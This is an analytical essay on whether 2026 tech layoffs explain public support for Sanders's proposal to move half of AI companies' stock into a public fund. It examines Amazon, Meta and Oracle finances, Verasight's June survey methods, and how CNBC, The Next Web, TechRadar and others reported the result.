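Amazon's cut of 16,000 corporate jobs would save $8 billion, or 4% of its planned capital spending, if each job also cost $500,000, which is probably too high.

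Oracle is the company most likely to have needed the savings from layoffs. A layoff tracker counted 30,000 job cuts there. If each saved $150,000 a year, the total would be $4.5 billion a year, only 8% of Oracle's capital spending but almost a fifth of its $23.7 billion cash shortfall. That would reduce the amount Oracle had to borrow, but it was still borrowing about ten times as much as the layoffs saved.

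### Cuts because AI does the work

At the April 30 meeting, Zuckerberg said that getting employees to work more efficiently with AI tools was "not the thing that's driving layoffs" at Meta. He said the same of the company's reorganization around AI and its work on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The Next Web summarized his message in the headline *Zuckerberg tells Meta employees the layoffs are about capex, not AI productivity*.

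This is hard to reconcile fully with what Zuckerberg had told investors on a call the day before. He described one or two people building in a week what would once have taken dozens of people months, and said that Meta was streamlining its teams "so they aren't bigger than they need to be". AI may not have been the reason Meta wanted to save money, but if two people can now do the work of a much larger team, cutting jobs is an obvious way to save it.

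On the call, Truist Securities analyst Youssef Squali asked Li how much of the 10% cut came from using AI and how much from the need to "stay fit". Li did not give a figure, but said that Meta wanted to use AI tools to build more products than before and that nobody knew what the best size for the company would be. This answer is consistent with AI having replaced some of the work, but it can't be used to estimate how many of the 8,000 jobs were affected.

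Amazon's position also shifted. In the summer of 2025, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, predicted that greater use of AI would lead to corporate job losses, as DW noted at the time of the January cuts. Galetti's memo about those 16,000 cuts doesn't mention AI as a cause. Jassy's forecast could support news reports that listed Amazon among the companies blaming AI for layoffs, but the company's explanation of the cuts does not.

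### Earlier hiring and struggling divisions

Some of the cuts can be explained without AI. Amazon had hired heavily when the pandemic sent shoppers online. According to DW, the January round completed a plan, begun in October, to cut about 30,000 corporate jobs. Galetti similarly said the round came from teams that had not finished reorganizing in the autumn.

Meta has also made deeper cuts before. It eliminated more than 21,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023, SiliconANGLE notes, in what Zuckerberg called a "year of efficiency". Its capital spending was far lower then than in 2026, so Meta might well have made some of the 2026 cuts without the big rise in AI spending.

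Reality Labs, the Meta division that makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, is the clearest case. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta cut 10% of the division's roughly 15,000 staff earlier in 2026. In the first quarter, the division lost $4.03 billion, about ten times its revenue of $402 million. Most companies would shrink a business with losses like that even if they had no data centers to build. Still, Zuckerberg said that Meta wanted to make virtual reality sustainable while it invested more in AI and glasses, so even here AI spending was a competing use of the money.

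These causes can overlap. A manager may have hired too many people in 2021, find in 2026 that AI has made the extra staff easier to spare, and cut them because the finance department wants savings. The question of which cause led to the layoff may have no good answer, and an executive who has to name a reason can choose whichever sounds best.

### Whether the bill covers the companies making the cuts

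Sanders named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in the essay introducing the stock transfer. These companies employ too few people to have made the largest layoffs of 2026. Amazon's January round alone probably cut more jobs than any one of the three has employees.

They are also much smaller businesses. Anthropic's revenue was approaching $47 billion a year in May, according to Lichtenberg, after growing 47-fold since early 2025, but Meta's was almost five times as large. xAI's revenue for all of 2025 was $3.2 billion, less than Amazon's sales over two days.

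The difference in profits is even larger. Amazon earned $77.7 billion in 2025. OpenAI's internal documents project combined losses of $44 billion from 2023 through 2029, and xAI's operating loss in 2025 was about $2 for every $1 of revenue. Of the three AI companies Sanders named, only Anthropic was close to making a profit. The companies making the big cuts were therefore the ones best able to keep their employees, while most of those Sanders named still depended on investors' money.

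The bill reaches further than the essay. Its threshold of $200 million in yearly AI revenue would almost certainly bring in Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle. Microsoft's AI business had annualized revenue of $37 billion, and Amazon's chip business had more than $20 billion. The fund's half would come only from the AI operations, so it would own no part of Amazon's warehouses or Microsoft's Xbox games.

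It is less clear whether the bill would cover Meta. Advertising supplied $55.0 billion of its $56.3 billion in first-quarter revenue. Its AI assistants for businesses were still free to most users, and Li spoke of charging for its AI products in the future. Meta uses AI to choose which ads people see, so the government could argue that much of its revenue comes from AI, and Meta could reply that it sells ads. Meta may have the best argument for staying outside the bill, even though its executives tied layoffs to AI spending most clearly.

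AI labs and large tech employers are hard to separate, however, because much of the new capacity is for the labs. OpenAI has committed to use about two gigawatts of computing capacity based on Amazon's own chips, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors, and Anthropic will secure up to five gigawatts. Amazon also owns part of Anthropic and recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on that investment in the first quarter. If Anthropic had to double its number of shares and give the new ones to the public, Amazon's stake would shrink by half. The bill would therefore cost Amazon money through both its own AI business and its stake in Anthropic.

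### Why layoffs during record investment may seem unfair

Layoffs at a company that is investing heavily may seem unfair to people, even if the investment did not cause them. The financial figures cannot show whether anyone supported the stock transfer for that reason.

People tend to accept layoffs more readily when a company has no choice, such as when it is running out of money and must cut some jobs to save the rest. Meta could not make that argument, because it made a profit of $18.7 billion in the first quarter, excluding a one-time tax benefit, and was about to spend more than $125 billion on equipment. Even if all 8,000 jobs were unnecessary, the company could clearly afford to keep them. The small savings make the layoffs even harder to accept, since an amount equal to 3% of the capital budget is a modest gain to set against 8,000 people losing their jobs.

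The argument is also about who benefits. Meta's employees helped build the business that now pays for the data centers, but if the investment succeeds, most of the gains will go to shareholders and a few sought-after specialists. The Miami Herald reports that Meta reduced annual raises in February while the pay gap between its AI specialists and other staff was widening. In the weeks before the layoffs, the company also announced that it would record employees' mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI agents, and Reuters described outrage among the staff. People who expect to lose their jobs are likely to resent being used to train software that may later do those jobs. Sanders makes a similar complaint on behalf of everyone whose writing was used to train the models.

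In June, Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, warned executives about the political danger of boasting that AI let them fire most of their staff when the real trouble was a competitor. Lichtenberg quotes him as saying that those who do so "might as well just go sign up for Bernie Sanders' manifesto".

It is reasonable to reply that a company has no general duty to keep paying for work it doesn't need, and that Meta's severance terms were better than most American workers could expect. Building data centers also creates work for electricians, construction crews and chipmakers, although those jobs are little help to a laid-off recruiter in California. And someone can think the layoffs are unfair without wanting the government to own half of the company. Longer severance or a higher tax on profits would address the complaint more directly.

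## What the June 2026 survey asked and found

Most people in the June survey supported the stock transfer, but the results provide little evidence of their reasons. Verasight did not ask why they supported it, and its question about the proposal did not mention jobs or layoffs. Support was 69% in one half of the sample and 64% in the other half, which read that the proposal was Bernie Sanders's.

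### How Verasight ran the survey

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) lists all 17 questions with their results. The firm surveyed 1,690 US adults on June 18 and 19, starting the day Sanders introduced the bill. Its later article, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), gives the end date as June 29, probably by mistake, since the article came out that day. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) repeats the June 18 and 19 dates and names the firm as the sponsor, so no client paid for the questions.

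The respondents belong to Verasight's panel, whose members answer surveys in return for points they can exchange for money, gift cards or charitable donations. The firm recruits some members by contacting random addresses or texting random phone numbers, and others through targeted online recruitment. It checks that each member has a real mobile phone, and it discards the answers of people who fail attention checks or finish in less than 30% of the median time.

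Any such sample has too many people from some groups and too few from others. Verasight corrects for this by weighting, so that answers from underrepresented groups count more and those from overrepresented groups count less. It used the government's Current Population Survey for May to match the sample to the adult population on age, race, sex, income, education, region and whether people live in a metropolitan area. It also matched the sample on party support and the 2024 vote. It did not match on employment or occupation, so the sample could still have had too many or too few unemployed people or office workers.

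Very few respondents can have lost a job in the year's tech layoffs. Tech companies announced about one job cut for every 1,900 American adults in the first half of the year, so a sample of 1,690 would include about one person who was laid off. The layoffs could still have influenced the result through news coverage, or because respondents feared for their own jobs or knew someone who had lost one.

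### What the question said and left out

Verasight told respondents that a senator had recently proposed legislation to "require artificial intelligence companies to transfer 50% of their stock" to a publicly owned fund. It asked whether they strongly supported, somewhat supported, somewhat opposed or strongly opposed the proposal.

"Require" is a milder word than "forcing", which The Next Web used in reporting the result. The respondents were adults of all ages, including many retired people, although the headline of Cawley (2026), *More and more US employees back forcing AI companies to transfer half*, refers to them as "US employees".

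The question describes a benefit to the public and no cost to anyone. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) asks whether the plan would dilute the holdings of public pension funds and 401(k) retirement accounts. Respondents who thought OpenAI's investors would pay for the fund might have answered differently after learning that their own retirement savings could shrink. The question also leaves out the government's votes in the companies and the forced breakups.

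Mentioning costs can greatly change how people answer a survey question. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a January 2003 poll in which 68% of Americans favored military action in Iraq to remove Saddam Hussein, but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Nothing suggests that support for the stock transfer would fall as much. Verasight also left out the most attractive part of the plan, the possible $1,000 a year, so a fuller description could have raised or lowered support.

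Verasight explained the proposal in a single sentence, which may have been the first that many respondents had heard of it. In *Contemporary Issues with Public Policy Polls* (2011), the pollster David W. Moore argues that when a poll explains a policy and then asks people what they think of it, the result is at best a guide to what the public might think if everyone heard the same explanation.

### The answers with and without Sanders's name

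Verasight ran a split-sample experiment, randomly assigning each person one of two wordings. Half read about "a Senator" and half about "Senator Bernie Sanders", with the rest of the question identical. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference in their answers too large to be chance must come from the name.

| Answer | "A Senator" (849 people) | Sanders named (841 people) |
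|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 21% | 24% |
| Somewhat support | 48% | 40% |
| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 21% |
| Strongly oppose | 12% | 15% |
| Total support | 69% | 64% |

Support averages about 66.5% across the two halves. This is the best single figure for the whole sample, although it combines answers to two different questions. The 69% better measures what people thought of the policy by itself. The 64% would probably be the better guide if the bill became a campaign issue, because voters would then know whose bill it was.

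The experiment may also understate the effect of naming Sanders. He had been in the news with this plan for more than two weeks, so some respondents who read about "a Senator" would have known it was him.

Most of the change was among Republicans. According to Verasight, 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans supported the proposal when no sponsor was named. When Sanders was named, Republican support fell to 48%. Verasight doesn't give the size of each group, but the first three figures average 69% only if Republicans were around 50% of the sample. The firm probably counted independents who lean Republican as Republicans. If Republicans were that large a share, their 11-point drop is enough to explain the whole five-point difference between the halves.

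Verasight calls the 48% support among Republicans a sign of "unique potential for bipartisan support". That is generous, since slightly more than half of Republicans opposed the proposal once they knew it was Sanders's. Still, 48% is high Republican support for a democratic socialist's plan to take half of an industry's stock.

### How precise the figures are

Verasight gives a margin of error of ±2.8 points. Pollsters normally calculate this range so that it would contain the true figure in 95 of 100 surveys if random sampling were the only source of error. The ±2.8 applies to questions that all 1,690 people answered, so it does not apply to the stock question, which only some of them answered.

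The margin of error for each half can be calculated from the published one. For a simple random sample, the margin on a result near 50% is 98 points divided by the square root of the number of people, or 2.4 points for 1,690 people. Verasight's published margin of 2.8 points is larger because weighting counts some answers more than others, which makes the result depend more heavily on fewer people and so less precise. The design effect, which measures this loss of precision, is (2.8/2.4)², or about 1.4, so the survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,200 people.

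With the same design effect, each half has a margin of about ±4 points. In March, Verasight (2026) reported similar margins for another of its surveys, ±3.4 to ±3.6 points for groups of 1,000 people, which would be ±3.7 to ±3.9 for groups the size of these halves. Support was therefore well above half in both groups, between about 65% and 73% without a named sponsor and between 60% and 68% with Sanders named.

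The difference between the halves is less certain. The polling firm Langer Research explains that comparing two separate samples needs its own test, because chance affects both. The results of 69% and 64% have margins of error of about 3.7 and 3.8 points. The margin for the difference between them is the square root of the sum of their squares, or ±5.3 points. The five-point gap is slightly smaller than that, so Sanders's name may have reduced support by as much as ten points or not at all.

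There is stronger evidence that naming Sanders reduced lukewarm support. The share who somewhat supported the proposal was eight points lower when he was named, with a margin of error of about ±5.5 points on that difference. Strong support and strong opposition were each three points higher, which fits the idea that a famous name makes people surer of their answers, but both changes could easily be chance.

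These margins also depend on treating Verasight's panel as a random sample. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), from AAPOR, the American pollsters' professional association, says that a margin of sampling error applies only when everyone in the population has a known chance of being selected. Verasight recruits some of its panel with known chances of selection, but nobody can know a particular person's chance of responding to its online recruitment. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the calculated margins, and no formula gives its size.

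### The missing "don't know"

The stock question had no "don't know" or neutral option. This is a bigger problem for the 69% figure than the margin of error, because many people probably had no opinion about a bill that was one day old.

Three other questions in the same survey let people say that they were unsure or didn't know enough. When asked about the motives behind AI companies' own proposals for regulation, 33% chose that answer, and 35% did when asked whether the government or the companies should have the final say in safety disputes. When asked whom they trusted to judge the safety of an AI model made by Anthropic, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation. None of these subjects is obviously harder to judge than a compulsory transfer of stock.

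Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested the effect of leaving out a "don't know" option. They asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and offered the option to a random half. That half declined to give an opinion 15% of the time. The other half could skip any question, but did so only 10 times out of 19,240. Average support was 67.3% without the option and 58.8% with it.

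The largest effects were on questions about taxes, the topic closest to the stock transfer. When people could answer "don't know", 20% did so on the capital gains tax and 38.5% on the estate tax, where there was no longer a majority for repeal.

These results allow a rough estimate for the June survey. If 20% of the people who read about "a Senator" had chosen "don't know", and the rest had split as before, support would have been 55%. If 33% had chosen it, support would have been 46% and opposition about 21%. Whether most Americans support the stock transfer therefore depends partly on how Verasight asked. The finding that supporters outnumber opponents by about two to one is more secure, because Elkjær and Wlezien found that the balance among people who gave an opinion moved by only about one point on average, although it moved more among those who knew little about politics.

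There is a reasonable case for leaving out the "don't know" option, because earlier research found that some people choose it to avoid thinking, even when they have a view. Forcing a choice gets them to state that view, but then nobody can tell them apart from people who guessed.

People who give moderate answers are the most likely to switch. Pew Research Center asked Americans how much confidence they had in Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, and gave a random half the option of saying they had never heard of him. In that half, the share answering "some confidence" was 14 points lower and the share answering "not too much confidence" was 17 points lower. The two strongest answers hardly changed. In the June survey, 48 of the 69 points of support came from people who only somewhat supported the proposal.

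The 21% who strongly supported it are a better measure of how many people had made up their minds in favor. They outnumbered the 12% who were strongly opposed, but two-thirds of the sample had no strong view either way. AI safety rules drew much firmer support in the same survey. About 55% strongly supported making AI companies publish their safety test results, and 89% supported it at least somewhat.

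A neutral option might also have made a difference. Near the end of the survey, Verasight asked whether AI companies do more good or more harm, and offered "about equal amounts of both" as an answer. 37% chose that answer, 37% said more harm and 27% said more good. So at least 32 of the 69 points of support came from people who did not think that AI companies do more harm than good.

### What people said about jobs and their finances

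Seventy-two percent of respondents agreed that AI will lead to fewer job opportunities. In a separate question, 47% were very concerned about AI leading to job loss and another 40% were somewhat concerned. These worries may plausibly have contributed to support for the stock transfer.

But fewer people felt a great deal of anxiety about AI's effects on employment and job security (19%) than about its effects in any of the other five areas Verasight asked about. Those figures ranged from 25% for mental health to 33% for privacy and for the authenticity of information. Employment also ranked lowest among people aged 30 to 49, so retired people, who have no job to lose, do not explain the result.

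The gap between 47% and 19% may partly reflect the difference between fearing for the country and fearing for oneself, since people can expect AI to eliminate many jobs without expecting to lose their own. But the anxiety question doesn't specify whose job security. The questions also offered three levels of concern but four of anxiety, and "a great deal of anxiety" is a stronger phrase than "very concerned". The 72% may also be a little high, because Pew Research Center notes that some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them.

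Verasight also asked whether various people and institutions had made respondents' finances better or worse. For AI companies, 25% said worse, 12% said better and 63% said they had made no difference. More people said the Federal Reserve (36%) and President Trump's policies (58%) had made their finances worse. A separate item covered big technology companies such as Amazon, Google and Meta, and 31% said worse. That figure is more relevant to the layoffs, since Amazon and Meta had cut thousands of jobs while OpenAI and Anthropic had not. But respondents may have been thinking of things other than layoffs, such as a subscription, an electricity bill or a small business that lost customers to Amazon.

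These answers limit how much of the support personal losses can explain. Even if all of the 25% who said AI companies had hurt their finances supported the stock transfer, they would account for only 25 of the 69 percentage points of support. At least 44 points, or nearly two-thirds of supporters, therefore came from people who reported no such harm. By the same method, at least 50 of the 69 points came from people without a great deal of anxiety about employment. A milder or more general worry could still explain the support, because the 72% who expected AI to reduce employment could include every supporter.

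The similar percentages, 72% and 69%, don't show how much the two groups overlap. They could be almost the same people, or more than a third of the supporters could be people who did not expect fewer jobs.

### Differences between age groups

The published tables break the answers down by age but not by employment status or occupation, so age is the nearest substitute. In this table, "anxiety about employment" includes answers of either some or a great deal of anxiety.

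| Answer | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the stock transfer, "a Senator" | 81% | 69% | 66% | 62% |
| Supports the stock transfer, Sanders named | 69% | 69% | 61% | 57% |
| Anxious about employment | 59% | 52% | 47% | 39% |
| Expects fewer job opportunities | 72% | 72% | 71% | 72% |
| Very concerned about job loss | 44% | 45% | 50% | 47% |
| Says AI companies worsened their finances | 30% | 28% | 24% | 20% |
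| Excited about AI for work productivity | 61% | 55% | 45% | 41% |

When no sponsor was named, support for the fund fell with age, and so did anxiety about employment. This is the survey's best evidence that job worries lay behind the result. The pattern makes sense because young people have most of their careers ahead of them and may find it harder to get a first job if AI can do a beginner's work.

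It is still weak evidence, partly because the groups are small. If people under 30 were about a fifth of the sample, each half had around 170 of them, and the 81% has a margin of error of about ±7 points. The difference between the youngest and oldest groups is too large to be chance, but the smaller steps from 69% to 66% to 62% could be. When Verasight named Sanders, support among the youngest group was 69%, the same as in the next group. Sanders's name is unlikely to put off young adults in particular, so the 81% is probably somewhat too high by chance.

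The other answers about jobs don't follow the same pattern. Nearly the same share of every age group expected fewer job opportunities, and people over 50 were slightly more likely than younger people to be very concerned about job loss. Young people were more likely to have some anxiety about employment, but not more likely to have a great deal. The share with a great deal was 20% or 21% in each age group under 65.

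People in all four age groups were equally likely to expect fewer jobs, so that belief cannot explain why support for the fund differed by age. It could still explain why support was high in all four groups, because it might have raised support by the same amount in each.

The larger problem is that a pattern across four age groups cannot show what causes support. Excitement about AI for work productivity also falls steadily with age, so the same reasoning would suggest that this excitement makes people want to take half of AI companies' stock. The four age groups can be ranked in 24 ways, so an answer unrelated to support has a one in 24 chance of matching its order. Verasight asked people to rate 45 statements, policies, industries and other items, so about two would be expected to match by chance alone. More would match because so many attitudes change steadily with age.

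Age is also linked to many things that could directly affect support. Younger adults usually own less stock, so they would lose less if AI companies' share prices fell. They were also more suspicious of the companies. Among those under 30, 53% thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were mainly meant to benefit the companies, compared with 39% of those 65 and over.

Even if young people were more supportive for reasons related to jobs, group averages do not show how each person answered. Among people under 30, 59% were anxious about employment and 81% supported the stock transfer. The published figures are consistent with two opposite cases. If every anxious person was a supporter, support among the others was only 54%, which would suggest that anxiety increases support. If every person without much anxiety was a supporter, support among the anxious was 68%, which would suggest that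 anxiety reduces it.

Verasight says support was "largely" even across education and income, but gives no figures. This counts slightly against the layoff explanation, since the year's cuts were concentrated in tech, where most workers are well paid and many have degrees. But people in other jobs read the same headlines and may have worried just as much.

A researcher with the individual answers could run a much better test by comparing support among people who were and were not anxious about employment, within the same age group and party. Verasight says it makes its nonproprietary data available through the Roper Center, an archive of opinion polls.

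### The questions that came first

Even the individual answers would have a flaw, because the questions about jobs came before the question about stock. The two versions of the stock proposal are listed fifteenth and sixteenth. Before respondents reached it, Verasight had raised AI's effect on jobs three times and had asked about AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks, systems that humans can't shut down and whether AI companies had damaged respondents' finances. By then, even someone who had hardly thought about AI and work that week would have been thinking about it.

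Earlier questions in a survey can change later answers by bringing a subject to mind or setting a standard for comparison. In a December 2008 Pew Research Center poll, 88% of Americans who had just been asked about President George W. Bush's performance were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 78% of those who had not. In another Pew experiment, 45% favored legal agreements giving gay couples the rights of married couples when the question followed one about same-sex marriage, and 37% did when it did not. The agreements may have seemed like a compromise after the question about marriage.

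These effects also appear in recent surveys and in other countries. *Generalization of classic question order effects across cultures* (2020) tested two well-known examples on 25,640 people in 12 countries and found that education made no difference to the strength of the effects. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a smaller effect in a survey about AI policy. Respondents compared possible rules for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, with the three subjects in random order. Whether the government led the regulation affected their choices by three to four points more in the second and third subjects they saw than in the first.

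The order of the questions in the June survey could have raised or lowered support for the proposal. Questions about job loss and dangerous AI probably made the companies look worse and the proposal more attractive. Respondents had also just supported three kinds of AI regulation by large majorities, and might have wanted to be consistent. But a transfer of half a company's stock could have seemed extreme next to a rule about publishing safety tests. Verasight had also asked about AI's benefits in medicine, science and four other areas, which may have improved people's opinion of the companies.

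The split-sample experiment cannot show whether the order of the questions affected support, because both halves answered the same earlier questions. Any such effect would have moved the 69% and the 64% together, so the comparison between them is still fair. Verasight could have measured the effect by asking a random half of the sample the stock question first. If support had been just as high among those people, who would not yet have read anything about jobs, the order of the questions could not have explained the result.

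## How news outlets explained the result, July 12 to 17, 2026

CNBC first published the layoff explanation on July 12. The Next Web and TechRadar repeated it within a day, citing CNBC. Outlets that relied more on Verasight's material gave other reasons, mainly distrust of AI companies and a wish to share in their gains. Some headline writers claimed that support was growing, although Verasight had asked the question only once.

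In its own article about the survey on June 29, Verasight presented the results as evidence that both parties want the government to regulate AI, at a time when Anthropic and the US government were arguing over the safety of a new model. It did not mention layoffs. The stock transfer came last, after the questions about safety tests and who should judge whether a model is safe. Verasight ended by asking whether investors had factored regulation and stock transfers into the prices they were paying for AI companies.

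### CNBC's report on July 12

The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技) summarized CNBC's story the same evening, US time, in *美国科技业裁员加剧 近七成民众支持将AI公司50%股权“充公”* (2026), roughly "US tech layoffs intensify, nearly 70% of the public support 'confiscating' 50% of AI companies' stock". According to Phoenix, CNBC reported that tech layoffs were rising even as corporate profits grew, that employees were unhappy about this, and that most of them now wanted a sovereign wealth fund to hold companies more accountable. Employees were worried about their job security, while companies kept raising capital spending to expand AI.

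The survey can't support most of what Phoenix's opening sentence attributes to it. Verasight asked several questions about AI and jobs, but none about tech layoffs, rising profits, capital spending or whether a public fund would make companies more accountable. Many employees probably were frustrated, as the reaction inside Meta suggests, but that is a reporter's observation about the year's news, not a survey finding.

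The word "employees" probably came from CNBC. *A Majority of Americans Now Support Seizing Wealth From AI Industry* (Landymore, 2026) links to the CNBC story, and the link's wording refers to a majority of US workers supporting an AI fund amid tech layoffs.

CNBC also cited Joseph Briggs's forecast of about 15 million lost jobs over ten years and his view that the effect on unemployment would be temporary. Briggs compared the likely shock to the automation of the late 1990s and early 2000s.

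CNBC drew on the Windfall Trust, a research organization, for background on sovereign wealth funds. The trust said such funds could pay for expensive AI infrastructure, buy shares in AI companies and bring some of the gains into public budgets. It also warned that a fund may have to choose between earning the most for citizens and building up its own country's AI industry, since the best investment might be a foreign company. This is a problem for a fund with cash to invest, but it would hardly affect the Sanders fund at the start, because that fund would receive its shares through a tax on American companies rather than choose them.

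Sanders quickly shared CNBC's report on X and wrote that "69% of Americans support my bill", according to Webull's *Bernie Sanders Cites Poll Backing Public Ownership Of AI Companies*. But the 69% came from respondents who had not read his name, and the question described only one part of his bill.

### How The Next Web and TechRadar used the story

The Next Web published its version the same day and connected the result to layoffs much more firmly. In its subheading, it called public ownership "fringe until the layoffs started". Under the heading "Why the mood shifted", it argued that layoffs alongside record investment are "what makes the ownership argument land".

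This is a plausible guess, but the article has no evidence for it. It cites no earlier poll showing that support used to be low, and it quotes nobody who changed their mind because of a layoff. The timing also fits poorly, because large tech layoffs had been going on since 2022, when Meta began cutting more than 21,000 jobs, while Sanders proposed the stock transfer only in June 2026. If the idea did stop being fringe, his proposal is at least as likely a reason. Landymore writes that Sanders "took the idea mainstream" when he proposed the fund.

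The Next Web was more careful in other respects. It set out the main objections, including property rights, lower investment and the risk that AI development would move abroad, and it expected the bill to fail in the current Congress. It also remarked that polling "captures the resentment better than it captures the remedy". This caution is sensible because someone angry about layoffs may support whichever remedy a pollster offers. The article also mentions Chinese court rulings that an employer cannot lawfully fire a worker to replace them with AI, which is a more direct remedy.

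The Next Web criticized the survey's wording, saying that asking whether companies should be "forced" to hand over stock invites a different answer than asking about the trade-offs. Verasight's question did leave out the trade-offs, but it said "require", and the word "forced" entered the story only later.

The article also omitted Briggs's view that the job losses would be temporary, and cited Sam Altman instead to show that the forecast was disputed.

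The Next Web concluded that the public will get a claim on AI's gains and that the question is "only what form the claim takes". It cited Senator Ed Markey's AI Accountability Agenda, which has "sharing the AI wealth" among its six priorities, as evidence that politics was moving in this direction. One survey and two senators are not enough evidence that the matter is settled.

TechRadar followed on July 13 with an article that ended "Via CNBC". Its headline reported a "surge in support as AI job losses mount". The word "as" suggests that job losses were causing the surge without stating it. The article includes no earlier figure for support, so it doesn't show that support had surged.

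Among other additions to CNBC's account, TechRadar cited a Goldman Sachs figure that companies operating in the AI industry had gained more than $27 trillion in market value since late 2022. This is nearly twice the $14 trillion that Sanders's office implies the whole AI industry is worth, so Goldman presumably counted entire companies, including the parts that have little to do with AI. TechRadar said that while these companies gained value, working-class Americans were seeing AI replace jobs and entry-level positions disappear. The 166,000 tech layoffs it cited are weak support for that contrast, because many of those laid off were well-paid office workers.

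TechRadar added electricity prices to the explanation. It reported that demand from data centers was raising Americans' bills, and that members of Congress from both parties had proposed a Ratepayer Protection Act to make AI companies pay for the energy they use. Higher bills affect far more households than tech layoffs do, so they could better explain the broad support for the stock transfer. But Verasight didn't ask about electricity, so its survey can't be used to compare the two explanations.

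TechRadar also changed Briggs's forecast. It reported "up to 15 million" lost jobs, which makes the forecast milder by presenting his main estimate as a maximum. But it left out that he expected the losses to be temporary, which makes the forecast sound worse.

TechRadar reported that support was 64% when Verasight named Sanders. It took the small overall drop as a sign of bipartisan agreement, but support among Republicans fell by 11 points.

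Neither The Next Web nor TechRadar used the survey's own questions about jobs, and Phoenix's summary of CNBC doesn't mention them either. The outlets relied on layoff counts and an economist's forecast, which contain no information about what the respondents were thinking. The survey found that 72% of adults expected fewer job opportunities. This finding describes the same people who were asked about the fund, though it doesn't prove that job worries caused their support.

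The agreement among the three outlets is also weaker evidence for their interpretation than three independent reports would be. The Next Web and TechRadar both took the survey story from CNBC, and neither added any reporting on why people supported the proposal.

### Distrust and a wish to share the gains

Human Resources Director, a trade magazine, also covered the survey on July 12. Tilo (2026), in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*, links directly to Verasight's results and quotes a different statement from the firm's chief executive than CNBC did, so the article was probably written from Verasight's material. Unlike CNBC, Tilo attributes the support to workers' growing doubts about big tech companies' control over AI.

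Tilo at least draws on what respondents said. Verasight found that 43% thought AI companies design their proposals for regulation mainly to benefit themselves, and 49% wanted the government to have the final say in safety disputes. But distrust cannot explain all of the 69% support for the stock transfer. Even if everyone in the 43% supported it, the other 26 points came from people who had not given that answer.

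The claim that trust had collapsed has weaker support. Verasight measured trust only once, so its results cannot show a fall. Tilo also writes that 30% trusted the government more than "prominent AI developers" to judge a model's safety, but the question was only about Anthropic, which 14% trusted more than the government. The other 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion, which makes it hard to describe the result as a collapse of trust.

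Tilo also cites South Korea's deputy prime minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, who told CNBC in May that the benefits of AI must also go to the public. Bae was speaking after unionized workers at Samsung Electronics suspended a planned 18-day strike when government officials stepped in. He expected more such conflicts as AI produced more very large companies. The Samsung dispute shows that workers who still have their jobs can argue over AI's profits because they want a larger share of what their employer earns. American supporters of the stock transfer could have had similar reasons, whether or not they feared a layoff.

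InvestmentNews, which covers the financial advice business, attributed the support to a wish to spread AI's gains more widely. Its article *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026) connects the survey to Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, which proposed an "American Equity Fund". Each year, companies above a certain size would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and every adult would receive a payment in cash and company stock.

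The essay weakens the claim that the idea was fringe until the layoffs started, because Altman, the head of OpenAI, had proposed collecting company stock for the public five years earlier. Under his plan, if a company issued new shares each year to cover the 2.5% and the public kept all of them, the public would own half of the company after about 27 years. In June 2026 Altman told Sanders that he would not support a 50% stake, but the main difference between the two plans may be how quickly the public would reach that share.

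InvestmentNews also discussed jobs, citing a February speech by Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr. Barr said that if AI replaced workers faster than new jobs appeared, the government might have to rethink the social safety net so that a small group of companies and investors did not keep most of the gains. He was describing a possible future, while CNBC and The Next Web explained the survey result by pointing to layoffs that had already happened. People can want protection against future job losses even if they haven't noticed many recent layoffs.

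Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan* describes the plan as "sorta like diet nationalization" and presents its appeal as fairly obvious, since the public would share in the profits and, having paid nothing for the stock, would lose no money if it fell. The article offers no theory about the public's mood. It notes that strong support was slightly higher when Verasight named Sanders, but not that strong opposition was too.

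Landymore, writing for Futurism on July 14, lists many complaints about AI: job losses first, then pollution, energy bills, training on stolen writing and art, and harm to people's mental health. This explanation is probably closer to the truth than a single cause, since employment ranked last among the areas in which people in the June survey felt a great deal of anxiety about AI.

### Ben Leff's explanation

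In the statements reporters quoted, Ben Leff, Verasight's chief executive, explained the result without mentioning layoffs. Landymore quotes him telling CNBC that the public sees such funds as a way to "distribute the gains from the AI industry" more widely. Tilo quotes him describing an "undeniable desire" in both parties for federal oversight, transparency and accountability, and for all Americans to share in AI's economic benefits. InvestmentNews reports his view in similar terms.

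Leff's account deserves some weight because his firm has the individual answers and could check whether people who worried about their jobs were more likely to support the stock transfer, but nothing in his statements suggests that he was reporting such a check. He also runs a business that benefits when its surveys get attention. The press release that Landymore links to announced "staggering" public support.

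His explanation goes beyond Verasight's question, which asked about "a fund owned by the American public" without using the term "sovereign wealth fund" or explaining what the fund would do with its money. Respondents could have imagined yearly checks, lower taxes, control over dangerous technology or a punishment for rich companies. The Next Web noted the difficulty, writing of Leff's description, "that framing is doing a lot of work".

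Leff is still probably right that many supporters wanted to share in the gains, since that is the most natural reason to want the public to own something valuable. But this nearly restates the answer people gave, so it explains very little about why they thought the gains should be shared. Someone might believe that the public supplied the training material, that the companies are already too rich, or that AI will take people's jobs. Leff's explanation and CNBC's can therefore both be true of the same person.

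### TechRadar's July 17 headline

On July 17 TechRadar published a second article, by Christian Cawley. Its headline began "More and more US employees back forcing AI companies", and its summary line was "Public support for AI appears to be running out". The headline was the week's clearest claim that support for the proposal was rising.

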